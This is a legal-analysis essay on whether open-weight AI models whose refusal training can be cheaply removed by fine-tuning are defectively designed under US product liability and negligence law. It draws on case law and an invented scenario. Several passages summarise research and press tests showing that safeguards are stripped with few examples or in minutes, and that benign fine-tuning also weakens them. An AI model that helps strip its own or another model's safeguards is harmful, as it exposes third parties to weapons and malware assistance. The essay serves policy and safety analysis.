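# When the ease of fine-tuning released AI model weights counts as a design defect

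## Released weights, fine-tuning and the idea of a defective design

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Developers usually train such models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who download the weights can often remove the refusals with more training. Someone hurt as a result may want to sue the developer as well as whoever altered the model. One option is product liability law, which makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries from defective goods. The claimant would argue that the developer designed the model badly because a little retraining was enough to make it dangerous. It is unsettled whether that argument can succeed and how a court would divide responsibility between the developer and the person who changed the model.

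### What a developer publishes

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a file of weights, often many billions of them. To produce a reply, the program converts the user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights by multiplying and adding, and calculates a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The program differs little between models, and nearly everything that makes a model polite or good at chemistry is in the weights.

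Training sets a model's weights. A training program feeds the model an example, measures how far its prediction fell from the real text, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights, L is the error, ∇L is the rate at which the error changes with each weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a finished model, using a much smaller set of examples. For instance, a law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, while a games studio might use dialogue. This produces a new file of weights, which its owner can keep or post for others.

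The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers send requests to them. A developer that publishes the weights gives up control of the model. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), points out that altering a released model takes far less money and skill than training a new one, and that the alterations are hard to monitor unless someone uploads the result publicly. The developer also can't feasibly take a release back. The report describes benefits of openness too. A company can work on confidential data without sending it to an outside provider. Modifiers can also sometimes make a model safer, as when the builder of a therapy chatbot adds filters for harmful mental-health content that a general-purpose developer might never have thought of.

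### Why refusals come off so easily

Developers build a chat model in stages. In the longest, pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text, including material on poisons and malicious code. A later, much smaller stage trains it to act as an assistant and to decline certain requests. This refusal training is a common type of safeguard, a term that covers anything a developer builds into a model to stop harmful outputs. It changes when the model answers, but mostly leaves in place the knowledge needed for a harmful answer.

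Some of the early evidence for this comes from 2023 experiments on two models now long outdated, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to make both models comply with most harmful requests. This cost less than 20 cents on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The altered models also answered requests on subjects the examples had not covered. Henderson and colleagues infer that the fine-tuning removed a general disposition to refuse and exposed behavior the models already had, rather than adding new bad behavior.

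Newer models have the same weakness. In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice showed that safeguards on Meta and Google models could be removed, in one case in under ten minutes, and that the altered models then answered requests about weapons and malware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Many people who misuse a model never need to retrain one, because altered copies are already available. The creator of one removal tool told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 modified models, with 13 million downloads. Google replied that such removal is "a known technical challenge facing all open models". A plaintiff could cite "known" as a sign that the developer could foresee the danger, and the developer could cite "all" as a sign that no competitor had found a way to prevent it.

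In a client alert about the same test, the law firm Akerman called safety training in open-weight models "a removable feature, not a structural property". That fairly describes refusal training, but it may be too sweeping for safeguards in general. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did for its GPT-OSS models, so that removing the refusals exposes less. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the newspaper that the omission might leave a model "naive" and unable to detect malicious use. Other researchers work on tamper resistance, which is how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard by changing the weights while keeping the model useful.

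Several companies let customers fine-tune closed models remotely, so closed models have some of the same problems. Henderson and colleagues concluded that a closed model with such a service is about as exposed as an open one. NTIA was less ready to equate the two, because a company that runs the fine-tuning itself can screen the customer's data and mix safety examples into it, and these measures do not work reliably once the weights are public. NTIA's distinction seems more important for liability, since a closed provider can still correct a mistake after release, while a publisher of weights has to get the safeguards right beforehand.

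### Deliberate and accidental weakening

A modifier is anyone who changes released weights, for any purpose. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses the wider term "downstream developer", which also covers people who build tools around a model without changing its weights. According to the paper, these developers range from individuals to large corporations, are spread across the globe and are probably growing in number. They can increase the risk from a model intentionally or by accident.

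Someone who fine-tunes a model maliciously wants to remove its safeguards or give it a new harmful ability. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose, such as better answers about tax, also weakens the safeguards as a side effect. Henderson and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on popular, benign datasets of the kind researchers use to improve general abilities. The models became less safe, though not by as much as after deliberate attacks. A plausible explanation is that each training step adjusts the weights to fit the new examples, and if none of those examples contains a refusal, nothing in the procedure preserves the model's tendency to refuse.

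It is not always possible to tell from the training data which kind of modifier is at work. In another experiment, Henderson and colleagues broke the safeguards with examples that contained nothing explicitly harmful and that moderation tools did not flag. The kinds of modifier differ in what they intend and know, which matters a good deal in law. Williams and colleagues observe that a downstream developer may not know enough about the underlying model to recognize the risk it has created, and that the original developer is unlikely to predict every modification.

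### Negligence and product liability

To succeed in negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, fell short of it, and so caused an injury for which the law gives compensation. The court examines the developer's conduct: what its staff knew before release, what they tested, and what they decided to do about the results. Releasing the model for free probably does not help the developer much. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that special treatment for open-source AI draws on a discredited theory of charitable immunity, and that the public benefit of a gift does not excuse the giver from due care.

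Under strict product liability, which spread through American courts from the 1960s onward, a commercial seller is liable for injuries caused by a defective product even if the seller took every possible care. The claimant must prove that the product was defective when it left the seller's hands and that the defect caused the injury. Claimants often plead negligence and strict liability together. In design disputes the two are similar in many states, because it is hard to judge a design without asking whether a sensible maker would have chosen another. American law recognizes three kinds of defect.

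A product has a production defect when it departs from its maker's own design. If one bottle in a hundred thousand leaves the factory with cracked glass and bursts, the bottler is strictly liable, however good its inspections were. The equivalent for a model would be a corrupted file, or the mistaken upload of a version that had never gone through refusal training.

A design defect is a fault in a product's plan, so every copy made from that plan has it. A car with its fuel tank where a rear collision will rupture it has a design defect even if the factory assembles each car perfectly. Many courts ask the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, which is a safer version that was feasible at the time of sale and without which the product was not reasonably safe. These courts apply a risk-utility test, which compares the product's avoidable risks with the benefits of leaving the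 design unchanged.

A product has a warning defect when its maker fails to tell users about a hidden danger that proper instructions would help them avoid, even if the product is as safe as anyone could make it. Henderson and colleagues recommended in 2024 telling customers that a model's safeguards may not survive fine-tuning, and a claimant could point to the lack of such a notice. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* notes that claimants can bring both design and warning claims if courts treat AI as a product.

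### Why fine-tunability is a question of design

When a developer publishes weights, the copies people download match the file the developer intended to release. A warning would help modifiers who want to keep the safeguards, since they can retest and repair the model after fine-tuning, but it would not stop anyone who wants to remove them. The person injured by the altered model will most likely never see the warning either. The remaining complaint is that the model's design lets a little retraining remove the refusals from any copy.

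The claimant still has to say which of the developer's decisions was wrong. A claim that the developer should not have published the weights at all would, if it succeeded, apply to every open-weight model of comparable ability and rule out the useful work people do with them. A narrower claim is that the developer should not have published the weights with refusal training as the only protection, which requires evidence that a stronger protection existed at the time of release. Fine-tunability is also harder to call a defect than a misplaced fuel tank, which benefits nobody, because many people download open weights in order to fine-tune them.

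### An invented case: D, A, B and P

Suppose that a developer, D, trains a chat model to refuse dangerous requests and releases its weights free of charge in June 2026. The refusals work in the released version, but D knows, as others in the field do, that fine-tuning can remove them. D is the base developer, meaning the party that trained the model and released its weights.

Modifier A downloads the model, deliberately removes its refusals and reposts it. A stranger gets help from A's copy that D's version would have refused to give, and injures P with that help.

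Modifier B, a tutoring company, fine-tunes D's model on lesson transcripts so that the model explains things as a patient teacher would. The transcripts are innocuous, but the fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals, and B does not notice. A pupil asks the tutor about a dangerous experiment, gets instructions that D's version would have withheld, and suffers burns. Henderson and colleagues imagined a similar case in 2024, in which a customer adapts a model for a school app without realizing that the safety measures are gone.

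Both injuries trace back to the same property of D's model, but they would make quite different lawsuits. In P's case, A and the stranger came between D and the injury, and both acted on purpose. A may well be anonymous or penniless, which gives P a good reason to pursue D. The pupil was harmed through B, an identifiable business that meant no harm and could have tested its tutor before putting it in front of children. *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, 2026) divides the industry into development, fine-tuning and deployment, and lists "liability fragmentation" among the risks that fine-tuning generates. B both fine-tunes and deploys the model, whereas in P's case A fine-tunes it and the stranger uses the result.

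The technical demands on D also differ. A safeguard that survived light, innocent fine-tuning might have protected the pupil even if a determined person like A could still break it. D's design may therefore have been defective in relation to the pupil's injury but acceptable in relation to P's.

### What courts have decided so far

News coverage up to early December 2026 reports no court ruling on whether openness to fine-tuning is a design defect. Courts have begun to hear design claims about other kinds of AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida let design-defect and failure-to-warn claims over a chatbot go forward in May 2025, as Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* recounts. The ruling came at the pleading stage, so it did not decide whether the chatbot was defective. Character Technologies also ran the chatbot itself, so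 nobody outside the company had weights to retrain.

A class action pending in the Northern District of California involves a company that releases model weights. Three Tennessee teenagers sued Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, in March 2026 over sexual images that perpetrators had made from their photographs with AI. In July they added Stability AI, which publishes the weights of its Stable Diffusion image models, as a defendant. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that the claims include negligence and defective design, and that the application on one perpetrator's phone allegedly relied on Stability AI's tools. The plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, seeks to represent everyone in the country whose childhood images were used in the same way in apps built on Stability AI's models.

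According to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, the complaint alleges that Stability AI released its first model despite knowing that the training data included abuse material, strengthened the safeguards in version 2, and then weakened them after users objected. If the plaintiffs can prove this, they can point to version 2 as a safer design that the defendant had already built and shipped, which most claimants would struggle to find. Michigan Public notes that version 2 was also much less popular than the models before and after it, and the defense may cite that as a drawback of the safer design. Stability AI says that it has "implemented robust safeguards" and that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong".

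The main grievance is that Stability AI left out protections it knew how to include, whereas D included protections that worked until somebody retrained the model. The dispute also involves modified copies, since CyberScoop describes how downstream developers could make versions that bypassed the original model's filter. Even so, a court could find against Stability AI without deciding whether D's model was defective.

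## Whether published weights are a product that someone has distributed

A court has to decide whether product liability law covers D's model before it can ask whether D designed the model badly. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarizes American common law in volumes called Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Section 1 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) makes businesses that sell or distribute products liable for the harm that defective ones cause. P and the pupil would therefore each have to show that weights are a product and that D distributed them within the meaning of Section 1, even though it charged nothing.

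### What counts as a product

Under Section 19(a), products are tangible personal property, meaning movable physical goods, distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, also count when their distribution and use are "sufficiently analogous" to those of physical goods. A file of weights is not tangible, so a claimant has to rely on the analogy.

Courts have generally refused to extend product liability to ideas, words and images. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) reviewed the precedents. In one, a mother blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son, and the court held that the game was not a product because the harm came from its expressive content. A cassette or disk can be a product even though the story on it is not. Apps are harder to classify. After a Lyft driver hit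 someone, a Florida trial court treated the Lyft app as a product because the complaint was that the app distracted the driver, not that any idea it expressed caused harm.

Two courts in California reached opposite results in 2023 in large sets of cases against social media companies. A federal court held that certain features of the platforms were enough like tangible goods to support product liability claims. A state court held that the platforms were not products under California law, though it let negligence claims proceed. Both are trial courts, so neither decision binds other judges. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), considers the status of AI models and other software unsettled, but points to some prominent recent rulings in favor of claimants, including a 2025 Missouri appellate decision that a ride-hailing app is a product.

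In *Garcia*, a court applied this case law to a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, died by suicide. She later attached the court's order to her Senate statement, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025). The court treated her complaints about the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks on suicide as complaints about content. She also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked reporting mechanisms, gave users no way to exclude indecent material and had characters with human mannerisms, and the court treated these as complaints about design. It held that Character.AI was a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The harmful conversations did not defeat the claim, because in the court's view the alleged design defects had made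 them possible.

Ramakrishnan summarizes *Garcia* as holding that chatbots are products, but what the court wrote was narrower. No higher court has reviewed the ruling. The National Law Review reports that the trial court refused to certify an early appeal, and Mondaq reports that the case settled before any decision on the merits. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, had warned that such intermediate wins might give plaintiffs false hope.

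The AI cases reported in 2026 have produced more arguments than rulings on this point. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, treats *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending the analysis of platform features to stand-alone AI systems, but defendants have not conceded this. Google argued in May that the "dynamic outputs" of chatbots are unsuitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). In a group of California cases over ChatGPT, OpenAI calls it a "software based service", and the National Law Review expects that label to be decisive if the court accepts it. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* covers three suits that are closer to P's because they concern a mass shooting, at Florida State University. OpenAI asked the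 court to dismiss them, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information.

### From a hosted chatbot to a file of weights

In one respect, weights are more like ordinary goods than a hosted chatbot is. Character Technologies ran its chatbot continuously and could change it at any time, which gives some support for calling it a service. D finishes its model, hands out identical copies and plays no part in running them, so it would struggle to call that a service.

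*Garcia*'s line between design and content is harder to apply. Age checks, reporting tools and content filters belong to an app, and D publishes only a model. The allegation about human mannerisms helps P most, because the court counted them as design and a character's manner of speaking presumably depends in part on the underlying model. P's complaint that the model's refusals are too easy to remove is similar, because it concerns how the model responds to retraining, not the merits of any particular answer. D would reply that the stranger hurt P by following instructions, and that instructions are information. P could borrow the court's reasoning that a design fault made the harmful output possible, but would have to stretch it, because the output came from A's altered copy and not from anything D released.

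The *Garcia* reasoning therefore probably applies to a claim about the durability of D's safeguards, but it is much less likely to support a claim based only on the text the model produced.

### Weights as information or speech

D might go further and argue that the weights are information, so publishing them is like publishing an encyclopedia. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat a mushroom guide as a product after readers who relied on it fell seriously ill. The court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which pilots use as technical tools and which other courts had treated as products. It also suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product. Weights look more like the charts, because people learn nothing by reading them and they are useful only when a computer runs them. The analogy to charts is weaker at the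 moment of injury, when someone reads the model's answer much as they would read a book.

The constitutional version of the argument relies on the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, including through damages awards. FIRE, a free-speech organization, argues in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), filed in *Garcia*, that if AI output has no protection, the government will have almost limitless power over what AI systems may tell people, and private litigants could use the courts to make developers remove ideas they dislike.

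The *Garcia* court agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech. But it found that the company had relied on analogies to video games and social media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". It drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions about content to an AI tool. The court said only that it was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage. More recently, a California federal judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms that predict what users will find interesting are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. That ruling concerned the selection of posts, so it only indirectly supports treating generated text the same way.

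D has a First Amendment argument that was less available to Character Technologies, because people at D chose to publish this particular file. P's best reply draws on *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which a federal appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that defeated DVD encryption, because the order was aimed at what the program did. P could likewise argue that the lawsuit concerns what the weights do when someone runs them. This seems a good answer to the claim that the First Amendment rules out all liability, though a court might still limit the remedy. The issue matters beyond product liability, since Character Technologies raised its speech defense against every claim, including negligence.

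### When a free release counts as distribution

Product liability does not require a sale. Section 20(b) covers other commercial transfers, such as leases, and includes people who provide products to others to promote the products' use or "some other commercial activity". For example, a company that hands out free shampoo samples is a commercial distributor.

Ramakrishnan argues that whether open release meets this rule depends on the developer's motive. Some companies release a model for commercial advantage, for instance by "commoditizing the complement", which means making something cheap or free because people use it with something the company sells. A cloud provider might give away a model hoping that customers will rent its computers to run it. Ramakrishnan thinks it arguable, "if not entirely clear", that such a release is a commercial distribution. A release without commercial motives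 is "almost certainly not" one, so product liability would not apply even if the weights are a product and their design is defective.

P's lawyers would therefore want to know why D gave its model away. Useful evidence might include internal business plans, or a paid hosting service that D offers alongside the free download. Many developers will have mixed motives. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes Meta's release of its Llama models as a strategic bet, and Meta has presented openness as compatible with profit. A university laboratory that publishes weights so that others can check its research is in a different position. Two identical files could therefore attract different rules, because product liability has always been mainly a law for businesses, and someone who gives a neighbor a defective ladder is not strictly liable if the neighbor falls.

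Courts could avoid these distinctions by treating every public release as a distribution, but Ramakrishnan worries about the effect on hobbyists. Everyone in a product's commercial chain, from manufacturer to retailer, can be liable for its defects. Suppose a developer releases a defective model for no commercial reason, and a hobbyist builds it into a free online application. If the developer counts as a distributor despite having no commercial motive, the hobbyist should too, and would be strictly liable for a defect that somebody else created. Judges could make an exception for hobbyists, who usually have little influence over the developer and no customers among whom to spread the cost of compensation. But Ramakrishnan argues that each such exception would make the law less orderly and predictable.

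The motive test also gives awkward results for those who modify a model. B, the tutoring company, operates commercially, although it might claim to sell a tutoring service rather than a product. A deliberately removed the model's refusals and reposted it, but if A did so for free and without a commercial motive, A probably falls outside product liability. P would then have to sue A for negligence or an intentional wrong.

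### Whether openness should bring immunity

The distribution rule has no exception for developers who release weights out of generosity. Choi says people tacitly assume that the label "open source" brings immunity from liability, much as charitable status once did. A patient injured by carelessness in a charitable hospital often could not sue the hospital. Most American courts abandoned that rule during the twentieth century because a charity's good works did not justify making injured patients bear the losses from its mistakes. Choi concludes that the liability rule should not depend on openness.

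*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) compares donated code to donations of contaminated food and blood. At common law, a donation's charitable nature did not affect liability, but legislatures later created limited safe harbors for donors. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) proposes holding open-source developers to the same standards as everyone else, with a narrow safe harbor for non-commercial scientific research.

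The best case for an exemption is that most of the benefit of an open model goes to people who never pay its developer, such as researchers who examine it for flaws and companies that adapt it. If the developer must pay for the harm while others receive most of the benefit, it may publish less than would be good for society. Nobel and colleagues add that a developer cannot perform some duties after an open release because it no longer controls the copies. They make this point about California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, whose requirements would in practice have ruled out open release of some advanced models. CDT (2024), a digital-rights group, also warned against broad regulation of open models on the basis of speculative risks. Supporters of an exemption can also cite the safe harbors in Choi's own account and the European Union's product liability rules,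 which leave out open-source software, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* notes.

These are serious reasons to be cautious about strict liability for gifts, but much weaker reasons for immunity from negligence, because a court deciding what care was reasonable can already count the public benefits of a release. The impossibility argument also has limited force against P's claim, which concerns the safeguards D chose before publication. And there seems to be little reason to give a company that releases a free model to sell more cloud computing the same protection as a food bank. If donors of code do need a safe harbor, the history of food and blood suggests that a legislature should create it. Choi's argument, however, shows only that donors owe due care, which is compatible with Ramakrishnan's view that a non-commercial release falls outside product liability.

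### The negligence claim that remains

If weights are not a product, or D did not distribute them commercially, P and the pupil can still sue D for negligence. The California state court rejected the product claims against social media companies but let the negligence claims continue. The *Garcia* court also allowed a negligence claim. Florida law imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others and who can control that risk. The court held that Garcia had sufficiently alleged such a duty because Character Technologies had released its chatbot to the public despite allegedly knowing the dangers.

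Control is harder for P to show, because D gave it up when it published the weights. P would have to focus on the period before that, when D could have tested how easily the refusals could be removed, strengthened them or kept the weights private. D might also ask the court to rule that it owed no duty to prevent crimes by strangers. Ramakrishnan notes that courts sometimes make such exceptions for policy reasons, but often decline to when someone steals a dangerous item and the harm was highly foreseeable and especially severe. His main example is a Florida case about the theft of anthrax. The comparison is imperfect because D gave its model away, but a court might think that voluntarily publishing a model called for at least as much care as storing a dangerous item.

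A negligence claim can also challenge the decision to release the model. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Few open-weight models would fit that description, given how many people use them harmlessly. P would more plausibly argue that D should have delayed the release until it had better safeguards. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for such disputes, partly because the jury then considers the developer's testing and release decisions as well as the finished design.

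P still has to prove that the stranger used a version of D's model. A company that serves its model remotely can keep logs of what people ask it, but D has no record of what happens on other people's computers. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse incentive to choose the riskier form of release, because victims will have more trouble tracing the harm. Negligence law at least counters this incentive, since a court may find the developer careless for choosing that form of release without a good reason.

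## The component-parts rule and the base model

If a court accepts that the weights are a product and that D distributed them commercially, D will probably argue next that it supplied only a component. A and B each made something new from the model, and D would say that the maker of the finished product should be liable for it. American courts have long accepted similar arguments from makers of valves, chains and truck frames. Under the component-parts rule, the supplier of a sound component is not liable for a defective product that others build with it, unless the supplier substantially took part in integrating the component into that product.

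The rule matters even if P and the pupil can sue only in negligence. *Reflections on Current Limits on Component and Raw Material Supplier Liability* (Mansfield, 1995) describes two federal appeals in which the suppliers of a valve and a chain defeated negligence claims as well as strict liability claims. Mansfield had defended DuPont in similar litigation, so the article is not neutral, but the outcomes of the appeals are not in doubt.

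### When a component supplier is liable

Under Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third)*, a commercial supplier of a component is liable for harm caused by the finished product in two situations. In the first, the component is itself defective and that defect causes the harm. In the second, which can apply even when the component is sound, the supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the design of the finished product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

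In a 2004 Texas case, a garbage truck rolled over and injured its driver, who sued the truck's maker. The maker tried to pass the cost on to the company that supplied the driver's seat. According to *The Buck Stops Here*, an article in the *Florida Bar Journal*, it failed because the driver's own expert had testified that the seat was not defective, and because the maker had designed the truck and chosen the seat.

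Claimants usually have to prove that one of the two situations exists. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* (2025), a model jury instruction, notes that lawyers call the rule a defense but the claimant has the burden of overcoming it. If a court treated D's model as a component, evidence that the altered models were dangerous would therefore not be enough. P and the pupil would need evidence about D's model itself or about D's part in what A and B made.

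### The press and the light curtain

The Tennessee Supreme Court's *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001) shows how the rule works in a factory. Davis worked on a line of presses that stamped metal parts for Sharp microwave ovens. Komatsu made the presses, and another company, Orii, drew the layout of the line to Sharp's specifications. Each press had a light curtain, an infrared beam across its front that stopped the line if anything broke it. But the layout placed a robotic unloader inside the protected area of the last press, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. In September 1996, Davis reached through the disabled light curtain to remove a scrap of metal just as a colleague restarted the line from the master control panel. The press crushed his hand, and he lost three fingers and half his thumb.

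Davis settled with Orii and continued against Komatsu. His expert criticized the line as a whole and said under cross-examination that he was not criticizing the press as a stand-alone machine. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu. The federal appeals court then asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether state law included the component-parts rule. The Tennessee court answered that it did, adopted Section 5, and observed that every court presented with the issue had accepted the rule. It did not decide whether Komatsu should win, because the appeals court had not asked it to.

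The judges relied on comment a in the official commentary on Section 5, according to which it would be unjust and inefficient to make a supplier check the design decisions of a business already responsible for the finished product. Other courts had added that suppliers would need to hire experts in every customer's line of work. One judge thought the cost would outweigh the benefit of giving claimants "an additional pocket to look to for recovery".

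A supplier's knowledge of the danger does not necessarily defeat the rule. In an earlier federal case in Tennessee, the maker of an industrial furnace knew the buyer planned to install it with an open pit around it. A worker fell into the pit, but the maker was not liable because the furnace itself worked as it should. Mansfield's chain supplier knew even more, since it had redesigned the customer's machine to remove the hazard that later injured a worker. D's knowledge that fine-tuning can remove refusals would not by itself make D responsible for whatever modifiers build.

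D could compare its refusals to Komatsu's light curtain, but the comparison is weaker than it looks, even though each worked until somebody else's design decision disabled it. Someone had to switch the curtain off deliberately before Sharp's line could run, whereas B did not know that its refusals had weakened. The curtain was also useless only in one particular layout, while refusals can weaken under ordinary fine-tuning for many purposes, so the weakness looks more like a property of the component.

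### Whether a model that works alone can be a component

D's chat model can be a component even though people can download it and use it without building anything. Under comment a, some components, such as valves and switches, do nothing until someone installs them, but others, such as a truck chassis or a multifunctional machine, "function on their own" and still serve as the basis for other products.

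In *Boyle v. Ford Motor Co* (2008), the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division applied this to a truck that Ford had sold as a chassis with an engine and a cab. Another company, Garden State, mounted a flatbed and a crane on it and welded on a rear guard to stop cars from sliding underneath. Michael Boyle's car hit the truck from behind, the guard broke off, and the car went under. A jury held Ford 70 percent responsible for selling the chassis without a guard, and the trial court entered judgment for more than $13 million. The appeals court reversed because buyers wanted a generic platform that could become many kinds of truck, some of which would not need a separate guard, and because only the company that finished the truck knew which guard would suit it.

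Before anyone modified the truck, a driver took it from Pittsburgh to Secaucus, New Jersey, with no guard. The judges said Ford would have been liable for an accident on that trip. The same object can thus be a finished product at one time and a component later. A person injured while using D's model unmodified could treat it as a finished product, even though the model might count as a component in the pupil's lawsuit over B's tutor.

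D's component argument is strongest if D publishes a raw pretrained model, the closest equivalent to the bare chassis. Such a model has had no training as an assistant, so most users would want to train it further before relying on it. The Massachusetts Appeals Court's *Ann E. Pantazis vs. Mack Trucks, Inc* (2017) quotes comment d, under which a supplier is ordinarily not liable for omitting a safety feature "peculiar to the specific adaptation" that a buyer makes. The refusals a model needs depend on its use. A tutor for children needs strict ones, a model that sorts invoices hardly needs any, and a model that flags abusive posts might work worse with them. Comment d would help D less if the complaint were that D had trained the model on detailed weapons material, because leaving that material out would make almost every adaptation safer.

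A finished chat model is harder to describe as incomplete. D has already decided which requests the model should refuse, and it expects many people to use the model as it is. When a company like B builds on the model, D could still call it a component, but D would have a harder time arguing that safety was the finisher's job, because D took on part of that job itself. Selling fine-tuning support does not stop the model from being a component, but it may amount to participation in the buyer's design.

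Under New Jersey's version of the rule, liability depends mainly on which company could have fitted the missing safety device. In *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996), a worker at a Maxwell House coffee plant was burned when a tank overflowed. Maxwell House had planned three safety devices and then left them out. The state's Supreme Court held that the tank's manufacturer was not liable. The Appellate Division explained in *Boyle* that the manufacturer could not have fitted the devices at its own factory, because one belonged in a chute outside the tank and another could be fitted only after the tank was in place. But the Appellate Division also held that a component supplier is liable for a missing safety device if installing it was feasible and practical while the supplier still controlled the component.

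That test could count against D. B can add a filter to its tutor or retest it after fine-tuning, but only D can make the refusals more durable before release. If a workable method for doing so existed in June 2026, the reasoning that protected the tank maker would favor holding D responsible. *Boyle* also relied on federal rules that required Garden State to certify the completed truck, and D would lack that support unless a statute gave B a similar duty.

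### When the modifier changes the component itself

In most of these cases the component remains recognizable after it is integrated. Komatsu's presses remained presses after Sharp lined them up, and Ford's frame remained under the crane. But fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. Section 5 covers a product "into which the component is integrated", and a claimant could argue that a retrained model contains no separate component, only an altered version of D's product.

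This objection is not decisive, because the rule covers raw materials as well as parts. In *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc.* (2016), the California Supreme Court described the rule as applying when a manufacturing process has "changed or transformed" a component or raw material into a different finished product, and a defect in that product injures its user. Under this description, alteration is normal, and the test is whether it results in a different product.

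B's tutor probably qualifies, because B combined the retrained weights with lesson software and sold the result for a purpose of its own. A's copy is much more doubtful, because A did not build it into anything and it is still a general chat model that differs from D's only in that it no longer refuses. A's change looks more like taking the guard off a machine, which courts deal with under separate rules on later modification.

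The reasons for the rule also fit B better than A. Comment a assumes that a business is already responsible for the finished product, so the claimant can still sue someone if the supplier is not liable. B is such a business, but A may be anonymous. *The Buck Stops Here* considers the similar complaint that the finished product's maker may be bankrupt, and replies that most product lawsuits carry that risk. That answer is fair when a responsible company existed and later failed, but it is less persuasive when a developer publishes weights knowing that strangers with no business will alter and repost them. The component-parts rule may therefore help D more against the pupil than against P, even though A behaved far worse than B.

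### Foundry dust, power tools and asbestos

Flavio Ramos worked in metal foundries for more than thirty years and developed a lung disease. He blamed fumes from molten metal and dust from the plaster, sand and limestone used in the molds. His employer's suppliers invoked the component-parts rule, and the trial court dismissed his case. The California Supreme Court disagreed because Ramos alleged that the materials themselves had made him ill while he used them as the suppliers intended, not that a finished casting had hurt him. The court left open whether the materials were defective or needed better warnings.

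In an earlier case, *Tellez-Cordova v. Campbell-Hausfeld/Scott Fetzger Co* (2004), the California Court of Appeal had reinstated a lamp maker's suit against the manufacturers of the power tools he used to cut, sand and grind metal parts. He said the work had exposed him to toxic dust. The dust came from metal and grinding discs supplied by other companies, but the tools released it.

The California Supreme Court limited such claims in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012). Crane and another company had made valves and pumps for Navy ships, and a serviceman's family blamed his fatal cancer on asbestos insulation and replacement parts that other companies had made. The court held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use. It distinguished the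 lamp maker's case because the tools there were made solely for grinding metal, which inevitably produced dust.

P could use these cases to argue that D's model contributed substantially to the injury. Henderson and colleagues inferred that fine-tuning mostly exposes behavior a model already has, so the dangerous instructions may have come from D's pretraining rather than from anything A added. In *Ramos*, the California Supreme Court discussed a case against a company that supplied raw asbestos to a manufacturer. The court distinguished it from an ordinary component case because the supplier's own dangerous material had allegedly injured the user of the finished product. P would say that dangerous knowledge in the weights resembles the asbestos.

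D would answer that asbestos fibers are harmful whenever someone inhales them, while most of a model's chemistry knowledge is useful to students and harmless in nearly every conversation. That seems right for general chemistry but is less convincing for detailed weapons instructions, which few legitimate modifiers need and which A's fine-tuning would make available to anyone.

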